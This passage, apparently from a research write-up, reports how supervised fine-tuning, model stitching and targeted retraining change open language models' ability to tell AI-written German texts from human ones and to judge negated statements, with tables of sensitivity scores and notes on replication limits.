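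| True or false, negated statements | OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |

Most of the improvement and most of the decline came with SFT. Exceptions included OLMo 3 Instruct, which got worse at judging chats only with DPO. The OLMo 3 base model already judged negated statements perfectly, so further training could not improve its score on them.

Having checkpoints from before and after SFT also made model stitching possible, which combines the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of the other. This works because both checkpoints descend from the same base weights. In OLMo 2, replacing the base model's first six layers with those from the SFT model lowered sensitivity on the textbook summaries to −0.48, about the same as in the full SFT model, so the early-layer weights were sufficient to cause the decline.

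Stitched models can also behave unlike either of the models they combine. With its bottom eight layers taken from the SFT model, Apertus fell to −0.50, well below both the base and SFT models. Stitching therefore shows which weights can produce a change, but it doesn't reliably measure the size of that change.

### Searching the SFT data and retraining

Laubrock next searched the SFT data for examples of the two judgments. OLMo 2's mix of 939,344 conversations contained 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, and Apertus's much larger mix contained an estimated 2,300. Laubrock found no requests in either mix to judge whether a text was AI-written. This fits the idea that SFT improves a judgment when the data includes examples of it. But the search used text patterns, so it could have missed unusual phrasings. Mathematical problems might also have taught the models to handle negation.

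To test the idea directly, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 of its original SFT conversations and about 2,000 added examples, which were labelled German news articles written by either journalists or AI. Only the added examples differed between conditions, and each condition had three seeds. The table shows the resulting sensitivity.

| Added examples | New articles of the same kind | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chats |
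|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Formal texts labelled as AI | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Same texts, unrelated question | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Ai2's official SFT checkpoint | −0.14 | −0.54 | −0.50 | 0.38 |

Training with correct labels greatly improved the model's judgments of news and textbook texts, including texts by other AI models. Training with random labels or on the unrelated question did not, so the improvement came from the correct labels rather than from practice with the task. Probes on the texts themselves worked about as well before and after training, so the examples had mainly changed how the model used information it already had.

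On the chats, training with correct labels made the model's answers worse than guessing, probably because features typical of AI-written news are more typical of human chats. A probe trained on news in the base model also ranked the chats the wrong way round, with a $d'$ of −0.44. If the retrained model had learned to rely on the same features, its answers should follow that probe's scores. The correlation across the 300 chats was 0.68, compared with 0.04 after training with random labels, so the model had apparently learned a rule for news and applied it to chats.

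The condition that labelled formal texts as AI is harder to interpret. The more formal half of the articles also contained more short texts and more business news, so the model could have learned any of these differences.

The experiment shows that 2,000 examples are enough to change the judgment, but it doesn't show what made the judgment worse in Ai2's own SFT. Training on the 20,000 conversations alone didn't reproduce the decline. Sensitivity on the textbook summaries stayed at −0.12, compared with −0.50 for the official checkpoint. These conversations were only about 2% of the official mix, and the fine-tuning adjusted a small set of added weights. Since the full mix is public, someone could train on all of it, then retrain with parts left out. Laubrock suggests starting with conversations in which the assistant talks about AI.

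Other researchers can't recompute the −0.34, because Laubrock can't share the German texts. The students have not agreed to have their chats published, the newspaper texts are confidential, and the textbook summaries are under copyright. The newspaper segments also come from only 14 articles, so their confidence intervals are probably too narrow. The negated statements are public, and one script reruns the main analyses.

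Someone could repeat the authorship test with new texts, but a different average would not necessarily contradict the original result, because the useful cues differ so much between news and chats. The retraining experiment is a better candidate for replication. Its human-written articles are already public, but Laubrock has not yet released the AI-written ones.
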